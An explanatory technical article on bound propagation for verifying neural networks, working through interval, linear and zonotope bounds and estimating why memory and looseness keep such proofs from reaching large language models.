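# Why bound propagation does not reach large language models, and what could be specified for them

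## What does it mean to propagate bounds through a language model?

Bound propagation is a technique for proving statements about neural networks. An ordinary run of a network starts from one input and produces one value for each activation, which is any number the network computes on its way to the output. Bound propagation starts from a set of inputs and produces a range for each activation that contains its value for every input in the set. It computes these ranges layer by layer until it reaches the output, where they may be narrow enough to prove, for example, that no small change to a picture alters its label. Testing cannot prove this because the set usually has infinitely many inputs and, as Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026) point out in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data*, a test checks only a single input.

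Language models are neural networks, so bound propagation applies to them in principle. But the published proofs for transformers, the architecture behind today's language models, concern small classifiers with thousands of times fewer parameters. Most of the reasons for this gap are arithmetical, and understanding them requires some knowledge of how a language model works internally.

### From text to scores and back

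A tokenizer first splits the text into tokens, which are words, pieces of words or single bytes from a fixed list. The list for the Qwen3 family of open models has 151,669 entries (*Qwen3 Technical Report*, 2025). Each token has a row in a large table. This row, called the token's embedding, is a vector of a few hundred to several thousand numbers. The model then works with one vector per position in the text, and every layer modifies those vectors.

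A transformer layer has two parts, attention and a feed-forward network. Attention moves information between positions. It multiplies each position's vector by three learned matrices to get a query, a key and a value. The score between two positions is the dot product of one's query with the other's key (the sum of the products of their matching entries). A softmax exponentiates a position's scores and divides each result by the sum of the results, which gives positive weights that add to one. The attention output is the sum of all the values, each multiplied by its weight. Several heads do this in parallel with different matrices. The feed-forward network treats each position separately. One matrix widens the vector, a nonlinear function acts on each entry, and another matrix narrows the vector again. The simplest such function is the ReLU, max(0, x), which replaces negative numbers with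 zero. Normalisation steps in between keep the numbers at a reasonable scale.

A classifier outputs a few scores, one for each class, while a text generator computes a score, or logit, for every entry in its vocabulary. A softmax turns the logits into probabilities. The program then picks a token, appends it to the text and runs the network again, so an answer of 500 tokens takes 500 runs. Each position can draw only on itself and earlier positions, so its vector depends on all the preceding text. *A One-Layer Decoder-Only Transformer is a Two-Layer RNN* (2024) centres on this dependence.

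### The verification problem

A specification consists of a set of inputs X and a property that the output must have for every x in X. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Robustness Verification for Transformers*, which introduced the first verification method for this architecture, write the property as a linear expression in the network's outputs f₁, …, f_K and ask for its smallest value:

minimise c₁f₁(x) + c₂f₂(x) + … + c_K f_K(x) over all x in X.

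If the minimum is positive, the expression is positive everywhere in X. Setting c to +1 for the correct class and −1 for a wrong class makes the expression a margin, the correct class's score minus the wrong class's score. A positive minimum then proves that the correct class scores higher than that wrong class everywhere in X. With ten classes, there are nine margins to bound.

The set X must be chosen just as carefully. Shi and colleagues choose one or two positions in a sentence and let the embeddings there move anywhere within a distance ε of their original values, while the rest of the sentence stays fixed. This ball is mathematically convenient, but most of the points in it are not the embedding of any word. It also represents only word substitutions. Inserting or deleting a word shifts everything after it, and *A One-Layer Decoder-Only Transformer is a Two-Layer RNN* identifies this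 as a gap in the earlier work. In *Automatic Perturbation Analysis for Scalable Certified Robustness and Beyond*, Xu, Shi and colleagues (2020) use a set of actual word substitutions, in which up to six words of a sentence may each be replaced by a synonym from a prepared list.

Computing the exact minimum is NP-complete for networks with ReLUs, so every known exact method can take exponential time. Zhang, Weng and colleagues (2018) mention in *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* that Reluplex, an exact solver of the time, could need several hours for a network of 300 neurons with five inputs. Their method, CROWN, handled over 10,000 neurons in about a minute on one processor core. It did this by computing a lower bound on the minimum instead of the exact value, and if that bound is positive, the minimum is too.

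Bound propagation on its own is sound but incomplete. A verifier is sound if it never declares a false property proved, and incomplete if it sometimes fails to prove a true one. When an incomplete verifier fails, the user can't tell whether the property is false or, as *Fast and Effective Robustness Certification* (Singh, Gehr and colleagues) puts it, the abstraction was too coarse. A complete verifier always reaches an answer given enough time, usually through branch-and-bound, which splits an undecided problem into cases and bounds each separately until all are settled.

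Sound bounds must also account for rounding, because a proof about real numbers does not automatically hold for a program that uses floating-point arithmetic. Singh and colleagues therefore round every lower bound down and every upper bound up, then widen the bounds further because floating-point addition can give different results depending on the order. They note that Fast-Lin, one of the tools they compare against, lacks this protection.

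### One small network, bounded three ways

Take two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each anywhere in [−1, 1], and compute

y₁ = x₁ + x₂, y₂ = x₁ − x₂, z = y₁ + y₂.

The x₂ terms cancel, so z is 2x₁ and its true range is [−2, 2]. Vorobyov and Ilyushin use this small network to show how much the choice of bounds matters.

Interval bounds store a lower and an upper number for each activation. To compute the lower end of a sum, the verifier uses the lower end of every term with a positive weight and the upper end of every term with a negative weight; for the upper end it does the reverse. Both y₁ and y₂ get the interval [−2, 2]. Adding these gives [−4, 4] for z, which is twice as wide as the true range. For z to reach 4, y₁ and y₂ would both have to equal 2, which would require x₂ to be 1 and −1 at once. The intervals don't rule this out because they don't record that both activations depend on x₂.

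Linear bounds keep such a record as coefficients, which a verifier can build in either direction. Backward propagation starts at the output, where z has the coefficients (1, 1) on (y₁, y₂). Substituting the formulas for y₁ and y₂ gives the coefficients (2, 0) on (x₁, x₂), so x₂ cancels before the verifier computes a range. Forward propagation starts at the input, writes y₁ as the row (1, 1) and y₂ as the row (1, −1), and adds the rows to get (2, 0) as well. In both directions, the verifier computes the range only at the end. If each input is in [−1, 1], z can differ from its central value of 0 by at most the sum of the absolute coefficients, which is 2, so its range is [−2, 2]. For inputs in a ball of radius ε, the maximum difference is ε times a suitable norm of the coefficient row.

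Zonotopes reach the same answer by writing each value as a centre plus a weighted sum of generators, which are unknowns in [−1, 1] that each represent one source of uncertainty. Here x₁ = ε₁ and x₂ = ε₂, with centre zero, so y₁ = ε₁ + ε₂, y₂ = ε₁ − ε₂ and z = 2ε₁. *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (Athavale, Teuber et al., 2026) gives the two rules for this calculation. A linear layer multiplies the centre and the matrix of generator coefficients by its weights, and this step is exact. The range of an activation is its centre plus or minus the sum of the absolute values of its coefficients.

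| Bounds | Kept for the middle layer (y₁, y₂) | Range of z |
|---|---|---|
| Intervals | 2 lower and 2 upper numbers | [−4, 4] |
| Linear, backward | a row of 2 coefficients for the one output, and a constant | [−2, 2] |
| Linear, forward | a 2 × 2 coefficient matrix and 2 constants | [−2, 2] |
| Zonotope | a 2 × 2 generator matrix and a centre of 2 numbers | [−2, 2] |

The difference in storage is negligible at this size, but it matters for larger networks because the interval column grows with the number of activations, while a coefficient matrix grows with that number multiplied by the number of inputs, generators or outputs. Linear bounds also generally need two sets of coefficients once the network has nonlinear steps, one for the lower bound and one for the upper.

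### Replacing curves and products by straight lines

Coefficients pass exactly through sums and matrix multiplications, but a ReLU is not linear, so a verifier bounds it between two straight lines. Suppose a ReLU's input y is known to lie in [l, u]. If the whole range is positive, the output is y, and if the whole range is negative, the output is zero. Both cases are exact. If the range includes both negative and positive values, the neuron is called unstable. The upper line then runs from (l, 0) to (u, u), which gives ReLU(y) ≤ u(y − l)/(u − l). For the lower line, any λy with λ between 0 and 1 is sound.

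If the example applies a ReLU to y₁ and to y₂ before the final sum, the true range of z becomes [0, 2]. Both y₁ and y₂ have the range [−2, 2], so both neurons are unstable and each has the upper line y/2 + 1. Adding the two lines gives z ≤ (y₁ + y₂)/2 + 2 = x₁ + 2, hence z ≤ 3. The lower bound depends on the slope λ. Setting λ = 0 gives the exact bound z ≥ 0, while λ = 1 gives only z ≥ −2. CROWN chooses these slopes for each neuron separately. A later refinement, α-CROWN, improves them by gradient ascent.

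A zonotope handles an unstable ReLU by scaling the old expression and adding a new generator to cover the error. With the formula of Singh and colleagues, each ReLU output in the example becomes y/2 + ½ + ½ε_new, and z becomes ε₁ + 1 + ½ε₃ + ½ε₄, which has the range [−1, 3]. Intervals give [0, 4], so the zonotope's upper bound is tighter but its lower bound is looser. Both ranges are sound, so a verifier can keep the tighter bound at each end and get [0, 3].

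Suppose we want to prove that z < 3.5. Linear bounds and zonotopes can prove this, but intervals can't. All three fail to prove z < 2.5, although it is true. Branch-and-bound would prove it by splitting on the signs of y₁ and y₂, which gives four cases. In each case the network is linear and z is at most 2. But k unstable neurons can give 2ᵏ cases.

Narrower input ranges help by making neurons stable. Athavale and colleagues run the same weights on inputs in [0, 1]. In this case y₁ lies in [0, 2] and needs no new generator, so only y₂, which lies in [−1, 1], needs one. They obtain [0, 3] for the output, but their error generator is twice as large as necessary. The formula of Singh and colleagues would give [0, 2.5], and the true range is [0, 2].

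Attention adds a difficulty that a plain ReLU network does not have, which is the product of two uncertain numbers. Each score is a sum of products of query entries and key entries, and both factors vary with the input. Let a lie in [l_a, u_a] and b in [l_b, u_b]. Since a − l_a and b − l_b are never negative, neither is their product, and multiplying it out gives

ab ≥ l_b·a + l_a·b − l_a·l_b.

The same argument with a − l_a and u_b − b gives

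ab ≤ u_b·a + l_a·b − l_a·u_b.

Shi and colleagues use these two planes. (Starting from the opposite ends of the ranges yields other planes that are equally sound.) The gap between the planes is (u_b − l_b)(a − l_a), which can be as large as the product of the two widths. If both factors have ranges of width 0.2, the gap is at most 0.04. If both range over [−1, 1], the gap reaches 4, and the planes alone confine the product only to [−3, 3], whereas plain interval arithmetic gives [−1, 1]. Tracking dependencies therefore does not guarantee tighter bounds. It helps when the ranges are narrow enough or when later cancellations make up for the loss.

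The rule for products makes it possible to bound the rest of attention. The exponential is bounded by a line above and a line below, like any function of one variable. For the division in the softmax, Shi and colleagues bound the reciprocal of the denominator and then treat the division as a product. The weighted sum of the values is also a sum of products, so the same rule applies. *Fast and Precise Certification of Transformers* gives the corresponding zonotope rules for dot products and the softmax.

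### Why the middle of the network comes first

Each of these replacements requires a range for every input, given by l and u for a ReLU and by four such numbers for a product. A verifier must bound the activations entering a nonlinear step before it can draw the lines for that step, and those bounds depend on the lines drawn in earlier layers. These ranges inside the network are called intermediate bounds. If they are loose, the lines are further apart, which makes the ranges looser with each successive layer.

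Computing intermediate bounds also takes much of the computation. Xu and colleagues describe the thorough method, which treats each intermediate activation as the output and runs a backward pass from it to the input. This repeats the backward pass at every nonlinear step in the network, which they describe as very computationally intensive. Their faster alternatives compute the intermediate bounds with intervals or forward linear bounds and use the backward pass only for the final output.

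Shi and colleagues mix the two directions differently, using forward propagation through attention and backward propagation elsewhere. They tested this on very small, narrow transformers trained on Yelp reviews, with one word's embedding allowed to vary. Forward propagation alone certified an average radius of 0.599 in 12.4 seconds, and backward propagation alone certified 0.947 in 140.4 seconds. The mixture certified 0.946 in 26.0 seconds, so it kept almost all of the backward method's extra tightness in under a fifth of the time.

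### Two models for the arithmetic

The worked figures from here on use two models. The small example model is the main classifier that Shi and colleagues verified, a transformer that labels a sentence as positive or negative. It has up to three layers and was small enough for them to train from scratch. Its input sentences have at most 32 tokens, or 16 when two positions vary.

The large example model has the dimensions of Qwen3-8B, an open text-generation model whose developer, Qwen, publishes its configuration file. The worked figures are for a text of 2,048 tokens, well below the 40,960 positions the configuration allows.

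| | Small example model | Large example model |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens | 32 | 2,048 |
| Width (numbers per position) | 256 | 4,096 |
| Layers | up to 3 | 36 |
| Attention heads | 4 | 32 |
| Feed-forward width | 512 | 12,288 |
| Output scores | 2 | 151,936 |

The last entry exceeds the 151,669 tokens in the technical report by 267. The extra rows are presumably padding, since 151,936 is a multiple of 128 and hardware processes such sizes efficiently. The other dimensions are consistent with the base model's card, where Qwen gives 6.95 billion parameters outside the embedding tables. The 32 query heads share 8 sets of keys and values, so each layer has about 42 million attention weights, and the feed-forward part adds about 151 million. Over 36 layers that makes 6.95 billion, and the embedding tables bring the total to 8.2 billion. Three layers of the small model, counted the same way, have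 about 1.6 million weights, some 4,400 times fewer than the 36 layers here.

The two models differ in their operations as well as their size. Shi and colleagues removed the variance term from their model's normalisation, so it involves no division, and their feed-forward layers use ReLUs. Qwen3 divides each vector by its root mean square and also normalises queries and keys. Its feed-forward layers use SwiGLU, which multiplies two computed vectors entry by entry. Each layer therefore computes 12,288 products of uncertain numbers at every position, not counting those in attention.

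The large example model is small by 2026 standards. The cloud provider Vultr lists a later model of the same family, Qwen3.8, with 2.4 trillion parameters, 92 layers and a width of 8,192. But the large example is still much bigger than the small one. It passes about 8.4 million activations from each layer to the next, while the small model passes 32 × 256 = 8,192.

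## How large are the transformers that have been verified?

Nearly all the weights in a transformer layer are in six matrices. Attention has four: one each for queries, keys and values, and one that merges the outputs of the heads. The feed-forward network has the other two. In the small example model, the attention matrices are 256 × 256 and hold 262,144 weights in total. The feed-forward matrices are 256 × 512 and also hold 262,144 in total. Each layer therefore has 524,288 weights, or about 0.52 million, and three layers have about 1.6 million. Biases and normalisation add less than 1%.

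This count leaves out the embedding table, which can have more parameters than the layers in a small model. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, the table would have 2.56 million parameters at this width. But the model only looks up rows in it, and verifiers usually vary the embedding after the lookup, so the table doesn't add to the computation needed for verification.

### The published cases

Later work has verified transformers similar in size to those Shi and colleagues verified in 2020. *Parameterized Abstract Interpretation for Transformer Verification* (Huang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) used models with the same dimensions. *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (Liu, Zhang and Zhao, 2026) used models with up to six layers of width 512, as well as TinyBERT, a compact relative of Google's text-encoding model BERT. All three groups verified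 classifiers that label a sentence as positive or negative, using sentences from Yelp reviews or film reviews in the Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST).

| Work | Layers | Width / feed-forward width | Heads | Perturbed positions | Weights in the layers | Reported time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shi and colleagues, 2020 | 1 to 3 | 256 / 512 | 4 | 1 or 2 | 0.52 to 1.6 million | 12 to 181 s, on models a quarter as wide |
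| Huang and colleagues, 2026 | 1 to 3 | 256 / 512 | 4 | 1 or 2 | 0.52 to 1.6 million | up to 100 s per radius tested (3 layers) |
| Liu and colleagues, 2026 | 1, 2, 3 and 6 | 512 / 512 | 8 | 1 | 1.6 to 9.4 million | 8 to 974 s (6 layers) |
| Liu and colleagues, 2026, TinyBERT | 4 | 312 / 1,200 | 12 | 1 | 4.6 million | 2 to 281 s |

The weight counts follow from the dimensions. Time ranges in the table run from the fastest method the researchers tried to the slowest. Shi and colleagues timed their runs on one NVIDIA TITAN X, and Liu and colleagues used two A6000s. Huang and colleagues report 100 seconds for a query at a single radius. They need about 15 such queries to find the largest provable radius for one word in one sentence, which could take 25 minutes.

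Other groups have worked on different tasks. *Fast and Precise Certification of Transformers* certifies transformers on long sentences in which any or all words may be swapped for synonyms. Checking every combination would take 100 to 1,000 times longer than certification. In *Are Transformers More Robust?*, Liao, Cheng and colleagues (2022) verified transformers that warn drivers about drifting out of a lane. The 2023 international competition for neural network verifiers included transformers that classify images, including one with about 75,000 parameters.

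### Do verifiers stop at a few million parameters?

The size limit people often cite for verified networks is close to right for transformers, but a little low. The six-layer model that Liu and colleagues verified has 9.4 million weights in its layers. TinyBERT has only 4.6 million weights in its layers, but if it keeps BERT's standard vocabulary of 30,522 entries, its embedding table adds 9.5 million, for a total of about 14 million parameters by the usual count.

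On the six-layer SST model, the fastest method took 11 seconds and the slowest about 16 minutes, so running time alone would have allowed a somewhat larger model.

Current language models are still much larger. The 36 layers of the large example model have about 740 times as many weights as those six layers. Mistral Large 4, from October 2026, has about 1.05 trillion parameters. It uses about 49 billion of them to compute any one token, which is about 5,200 times as many as the largest model in the table has.

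### Why parameter count says little about difficulty

In Liu and colleagues' results, TinyBERT took between 2.3 and 4.1 times as long to verify as their three-layer model, depending on the dataset and the method, although the two have almost the same number of weights in their layers (4.6 million and 4.7 million). TinyBERT has one more layer, four more heads and a wider feed-forward network. Depth seems to matter most, since going from one layer to six multiplied the weights by six but the time of the fastest method by about 100 on Yelp and 190 on SST.

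Parameter count also doesn't reflect the length of the input. A transformer applies the same weights at every position, so a text of 2,048 tokens needs no more parameters than one of 32 but produces 64 times as many activations.

The results also depend on how much of the input may vary. For the three-layer Yelp models of Shi and colleagues, the average provable radius was 0.072 with one perturbed position and 0.035 with two, even though the sentences in the second test were shorter. Huang and colleagues did not test more than three positions because the radius shrinks so much that the methods become hard to compare. They point out that a change to one token reaches every position from the second layer on, and conclude that their method can handle inputs in which all positions vary. This is true only in a limited sense, because the varying activations in the second layer all depend on the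 256 numbers of a single embedding. Freeing 32 embeddings would give 8,192 independent numbers.

Two models with identical dimensions can differ a lot in how hard they are to verify, because training determines how tight the bounds are. Comparing the radius the bounds can prove for each model with the largest radius any method could prove shows this clearly.

### Tightness as the limit

Shi and colleagues left out BERT because they thought its bounds would be too loose, and did not give memory or running time as reasons. Their method in principle works for any number of layers. BERT's smaller version has 12 layers of width 768, or about 85 million weights by the same count, which is 54 times as many as their three-layer model has.

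Their own results show how quickly the bounds loosen. For each position in a sentence, they tried every word in the vocabulary and recorded the distance to the nearest one that changes the label. No provable radius can exceed this distance. The averages for Yelp, measuring distance with the Euclidean norm, were:

| Layers | Distance to the nearest label-changing word | Radius proved with linear bounds | Radius proved with intervals |
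|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.005 | 0.483 | 0.00031 |
| 2 | 1.103 | 0.149 | 0.00000022 |
| 3 | 1.090 | 0.072 | 0.00000000071 |

As depth increases, the distance hardly changes, but the radius from linear bounds falls from 48% of that distance to 7%. On SST it falls from 69% to 29%, with the same architecture and the same number of weights in the layers. Some of the fall could reflect a real loss of robustness, since deeper models may be more fragile at points in the ball around an embedding that are not words. But it is hard to see how fragility could explain why the radius from interval bounds shrinks by a factor of several hundred with each layer.

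The data don't support a single estimate of how much the radius would shrink in a 36-layer model. In these experiments, the radius from linear bounds roughly halved between the second and third layers on both datasets. If each of the next 33 layers halved it again, the radius would shrink by a factor of 8.6 billion. When Huang and colleagues trained their own models and ran the same method on SST, adding a third layer reduced the radius by only 18%. At that rate, the factor would be about 640. Two or three layers are too few to tell which figure is closer, and the change in width and architecture could make either irrelevant.

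Better rules recover some of the loss. Shi and colleagues bound each product ab with one of two sound pairs of planes, but any blend of the two lower planes, or of the two upper ones, is also sound. If a and b both lie in [−1, 1], the two lower planes are −a − b − 1 and a + b − 1, and each alone gives the product a lower bound of −3. Their average is the constant −1, which is the product's true minimum. In both 2026 papers, the verifier tunes the blend for each product by gradient methods to make the final margin as large as possible.

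With this change, Huang and colleagues raised the average provable radius at three layers by 9% on Yelp and 3% on SST. Liu and colleagues found almost no gain at one layer but radii up to 3.6 times larger at six layers. The gain therefore seems to grow with depth, but it's small next to the losses in the table above. Huang and colleagues still left out larger pre-trained models, citing the limits of current techniques and a shortage of GPU resources.

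### Normalisation

The verified classifiers are also simpler than language models in ways that the number of weights doesn't measure. The most important simplification may be in the normalisation. A standard transformer normalises a vector by subtracting the mean of its entries and dividing by their standard deviation. The models of Shi and colleagues skip the division, with almost no loss of accuracy. The plain models of Liu and colleagues and the models of Liao and colleagues also skip it.

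Shi and colleagues measured how much this helps. With standard normalisation, a one-layer Yelp model had an average provable radius of about 0.1% of the distance to the nearest label-changing word, compared with 48% for the simplified model. Standard normalisation reduced the radius far more than adding two layers did.

Most current decoders (transformers that generate text), including the large example model, use RMS normalisation, which doesn't subtract the mean but still involves a division. Chaining the published rules for squares, square roots, reciprocals and products gives sound bounds on it, but the same problem arises as with the standard deviation.

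For a vector with entries t and 1 − t, where t lies in [−0.2, 1.2], the mean of the squares is never below 0.25. The divisor is the square root of that mean, so it is at least 0.5, and the division at most doubles an entry. But each entry's own range includes zero, so the rule of Shi and colleagues gives its square a lower bound of 0. The lower bound on the divisor then depends only on the small constant that models add under the root to avoid dividing by zero. If that constant is 10⁻⁶, the verifier's bounds allow the division to multiply an entry by up to 1,000.

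This particular failure can be avoided with the inequality x² ≥ x − 0.25, which holds for every x. Applying it to both entries makes t cancel and gives the exact minimum of 0.25. Shi and colleagues exclude such lines because they can be negative, and a square root needs a non-negative input. A rule that only required the sum to be non-negative could use them. How much that would help in a real model is an open question. A developer also can't simply remove the division from a model that was trained with it.

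### Attention, gates and rotary positions

Attention is the best-studied part. Shi and colleagues gave linear rules for it, *Fast and Precise Certification of Transformers* gave zonotope rules, and *Convex Bounds on the Softmax Function with Applications to Robustness Verification* (Wei, Wu and colleagues, 2023) gave tighter, curved bounds for the softmax. Suppose attention divides its weight between two positions, and the difference between their scores lies in [−2, 2]. When the scores are equal, each position has a weight of 0.5. At that point the older linear rules allow any weight from 0.21 to 0.91, while Wei and colleagues' best curves allow 0.32 to 0.67.

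Bound propagation needs linear bounds, and a tangent to one of these curves is a sound one. The effect on a complete proof is smaller than the example suggests. When Liu and colleagues used the softmax bounds on a three-layer SST model at a fixed radius, the lower bound on the margin improved by 1.2% on average. Their own rule for products improved it by 0.5%, and the two together improved it by 1.6%.

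Liao and colleagues replaced the softmax with sparsemax, a piecewise-linear function that can set attention weights to exactly zero. This allowed them to pass the whole network to an exact solver. The approach requires a model trained with sparsemax, which rules out the usual language models.

Gated feed-forward units such as SwiGLU need no new theory, because they apply a smooth curve to one of two vectors and then multiply the two, and existing rules cover both steps. But the classifiers in the table use ReLUs in their feed-forward networks, so there is no measurement of how fast the bounds loosen when every such network multiplies uncertain numbers together.

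Rotary position encoding is the easiest of the additions. It rotates pairs of query and key entries through an angle that depends on the token's position. For a fixed position the angle is constant, so the rotation is an ordinary matrix multiplication and symbolic bounds pass through it exactly. Interval bounds, however, can widen by a factor of up to √2. The angles become a problem only if the specification allows inserting or deleting tokens, because this shifts all later tokens and the verifier has to treat each shift as a separate case.

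### Choosing between experts

Mistral Large 4 is a mixture of experts, so it can leave more than 95% of its parameters idle for each token. In such a model, a layer has many feed-forward networks, called experts, instead of the usual one. A small matrix, the router, gives each expert a score at each position. The layer runs only the few experts with the highest scores and adds their weighted outputs. None of the classifiers in the table has a router.

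Routing is hard to bound because it is discontinuous. A tiny change in a router's score can replace one expert with another whose output is very different. A ReLU bends at zero but never jumps, so the error from enclosing it between lines is at most a quarter of the input range's width and vanishes as the range narrows.

Suppose a layer runs whichever of two experts has the higher score. Their scores are x and −x, and their outputs are 1 and −1. If x lies in [−0.001, 0.001], the output can be either 1 or −1, so sound bounds must include both. Narrowing the range doesn't tighten these bounds as long as it still contains zero.

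A verifier would begin by bounding each expert's score. If the lowest possible score of every selected expert is above the highest possible score of every rejected one, the selection cannot change, and the layer can be treated like an ordinary feed-forward network with extra weights. Otherwise, the verifier can either compute one enclosure that covers the outputs of every possible selection, which takes little compute but may be very loose, or split the problem into cases, as branch-and-bound does, with the condition in each case that a particular set of experts has the highest scores.

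The number of cases grows quickly because experts are selected separately at each position. If either of two experts could take the last place at each of ten positions, a single layer has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations, and undecided selections in later layers multiply that number. The verifier also has to bound every expert that might be selected, including those the model would not run on the original text. The 49 billion active parameters of Mistral Large 4 are therefore a lower limit on the weights involved, and the actual number depends on how many selections remain undecided. The large example model has no experts to choose between, so the calculations for it don't include this extra work.

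## How much memory do symbolic bounds need?

Forward linear bounds express every activation in terms of the input coordinates that may vary, so a verifier stores one coefficient for each pair of an activation and a coordinate. If a text has n tokens and the model has width d, each layer passes n × d activations to the next. With k varying coordinates, the coefficient matrix between two layers has

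n × d × k

entries. The same formula holds for a zonotope if k is the number of generators. Linear bounds usually need one matrix for the lower bounds and another for the upper bounds, which doubles the total, while a zonotope needs only one.

The specifications of Shi and colleagues let all d numbers in a perturbed position's embedding vary. With one perturbed position, k = d and the matrix has n × d² entries. If every position is perturbed, k = n × d and the matrix has n² × d² entries.

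The small example model with one perturbed position needs 32 × 256 × 256 coefficients, or about 2.1 million. At 4 bytes each, they take 8.4 MB. The large example model needs 2,048 × 4,096 × 4,096, or about 34 billion, which take 137 GB.

| | Small example model | Large example model |
|---|---|---|
| Activations passed between layers | 8,192 | 8.4 million |
| Interval bounds, both sides | 66 kB | 67 MB |
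| Linear bounds, one perturbed position | 8.4 MB | 137 GB |
| Linear bounds, all positions perturbed | 268 MB | 281 TB |

These figures are calculated from the models' dimensions, not measured. The rows for linear bounds include only the lower or the upper bounds, not both, and assume dense storage, in which a zero takes as much space as any other number. Using two-byte numbers would halve every figure, but rounding errors would be larger, so the bounds would have to be wider to remain sound.

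The large model's text is 64 times as long and its vectors are 16 times as wide. With one perturbed position, the matrix size is proportional to the length times the square of the width, so it grows by a factor of 64 × 16² = 16,384. With all positions perturbed, it is proportional to the square of the length as well, and the factor is about a million. The large model's weights take 33 GB in the same 4-byte format, so the bounds for one perturbed token need about four times as much memory as the model.

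These totals do not grow with depth, because a verifier can discard a layer's matrix once it has the next one. But the activations inside a layer also need coefficients. The feed-forward network of the large example model computes two vectors of 12,288 numbers at each position, and storing their coefficients for all positions at once would take 825 GB. Because this network processes each position separately, the verifier can handle one position at a time, which takes only 403 MB. Attention combines positions, so the verifier must keep coefficients for the keys and values of all the positions attention draws on. These add 69 GB to the 137 GB, before the verifier stores any attention scores.

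The specification determines k, so a narrower specification can reduce it. Suppose the text may contain any of seven synonyms in place of one token, and the verifier allows every weighted average of the eight embeddings. Seven numbers determine the average, so k is 7 instead of 4,096, and the matrix takes 235 MB. If all 2,048 tokens had seven synonyms each, k would be 14,336 and the matrix would still take 481 GB, though that is nearly 600 times less than 281 TB.

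### How a zonotope grows

Forward linear bounds keep k fixed throughout the network because they add the error from each nonlinear step to a constant. Zonotopes give each error a new generator, as in the earlier ReLU example. Winninger, Urban and Wei, in *Scaling Hybrid Constrained Zonotopes with Optimisation*, write the rule for a convex curve as

y = λx + μ + βε_new,

where λ is the slope of the replacement line, μ shifts it to the middle of the gap and β is half the gap's height. If two later activations both contain ε_new and the network subtracts one from the other, some or all of the error cancels. In return, k increases with every nonlinear step.

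In the large example model, each of the 12,288 gated feed-forward entries at a position adds one generator for its curve and another for its product. At that point both occur in a single activation, so the verifier can merge them without losing anything. This leaves one new generator per entry, and with all positions varying the layer adds at least

2,048 × 12,288 = 25,165,824

generators, or about 25 million. Attention and normalisation add more.

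At first, each of these generators occurs in only one activation, so storing them takes 25 million numbers, or about 100 MB. The matrix that narrows the vector then spreads every generator over the 4,096 activations at its position. The resulting coefficients would take up 412 GB, but the verifier doesn't need to store them, because they are the columns of the weight matrix multiplied by the error sizes.

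This shortcut no longer works at the next attention layer, which mixes the positions. A dense matrix for 8.4 million activations and 25 million generators takes 844 TB, though in a causal decoder about half the entries are zero because no position depends on later ones. After 36 layers, the feed-forward networks alone have added 906 million generators, and the dense matrix would take about 30,000 TB. By the same count, the three-layer small model needs at most 49,152 generators and 1.6 GB.

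Computing time grows as well. For a state of p activations and L steps, *Abstract Interpretation of Fixpoint Iterators with Applications to Neural Networks* (Müller, Fischer and colleagues, 2023) gives a running time of order L²p³ for zonotopes and Lp² for intervals. The zonotope figure follows from the growing number of generators. If each step adds about p generators, the state has about ip of them after i steps, and multiplying a p × p weight matrix by a p × ip coefficient matrix takes about ip³ operations. Summing over L steps gives roughly L²p³/2.

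More expressive zonotopes can need far more memory than the formula n × d × k suggests. Winninger, Urban and Wei study a kind that can represent a ReLU exactly because it adds linear constraints and generators with only two possible values. They report that 1,000 variables and 1,000 generators take about 10 GB in dense storage, whereas the coefficient matrix of an ordinary zonotope of that size takes 4 MB. Most of the entries are zero, so sparse storage reduces the 10 GB to 300 MB. They conclude that the method still needs work before it can verify large language models.

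Sparse storage would help an ordinary zonotope less in a transformer. Softmax weights are always positive, so attention mixes some of every unmasked position into its output. After an attention layer, most of a generator's coefficients at later positions are usually nonzero, even if many are tiny.

DeepT, the verifier introduced in *Fast and Precise Certification of Transformers*, changes the shape of the set. The generators of an ordinary zonotope vary independently, so it has to use a box to enclose a Euclidean ball around an embedding. With 256 coordinates, the corners of that box are √256 = 16 times as far from the centre as the surface of the ball. DeepT's Multi-norm Zonotope can instead limit the generators jointly, by bounding the sum of their absolute values or their Euclidean length, without extra coefficients. DeepT certified radii that were on average 28 times larger than those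 of the best earlier method, but this compares whole verifiers and does not isolate the effect of any single rule.

The exponentials, reciprocals and products in a softmax can each widen the matrix too, unless the verifier has some way of removing generators.

### Merging generators

A verifier can replace a zonotope with a slightly larger one that has fewer generators. The result is still sound because the new set contains the old one. In practice, according to Albarghouthi's *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021), the verifier occasionally projects out some generators chosen by a heuristic. *RAZeR* (2026) names two common methods: enclosing the surplus generators in a box and absorbing them into the remaining ones.

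Take two activations that share four generators:

a = 2ε₁ + 0.2ε₂ + 0.1ε₃ + 0.1ε₄

b = ε₁ + 0.2ε₂ + 0.1ε₃ − 0.1ε₄

To box the small generators, a verifier can proceed as follows.

1. Add up the absolute coefficients of each generator. This gives 3 for ε₁, 0.4 for ε₂ and 0.2 for each of the other two.
2. Keep the generators with the largest totals, here only ε₁.
3. For each activation, add up the absolute coefficients of the generators to be dropped. This gives 0.4 for a and 0.4 for b.
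4. Give each activation a new generator of its own with that coefficient.

The result is a = 2ε₁ + 0.4ε₅ and b = ε₁ + 0.4ε₆, with three generators instead of four. The ranges of a and b are still [−2.4, 2.4] and [−1.4, 1.4], but the merger loosens the bound when a later layer computes a − b. Before the merger, most of the small terms cancelled and the range of a − b was [−1.2, 1.2]. Afterwards it is [−1.8, 1.8], because the new expressions don't record that the small errors in a and b were related.

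Absorption lengthens the generators that remain. In the example, ε₂ has coefficients (0.2, 0.2) and ε₃ has (0.1, 0.1). They point in the same direction, so one generator with coefficients (0.3, 0.3) replaces both exactly. When the directions differ, the verifier writes the dropped generator as a combination of the kept ones and lengthens each kept generator by the amount it contributes to that combination, which usually makes the set larger than necessary.

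Which method loses less depends on the layers that follow. In the example, boxing would have been harmless if no later layer had combined a with b. Common reduction methods account only for how tightly they enclose the current set. *RAZeR* chooses between boxing and absorption for each generator using a quickly computed estimate of the future loss. It also notes that more aggressive reduction usually gives more conservative results.

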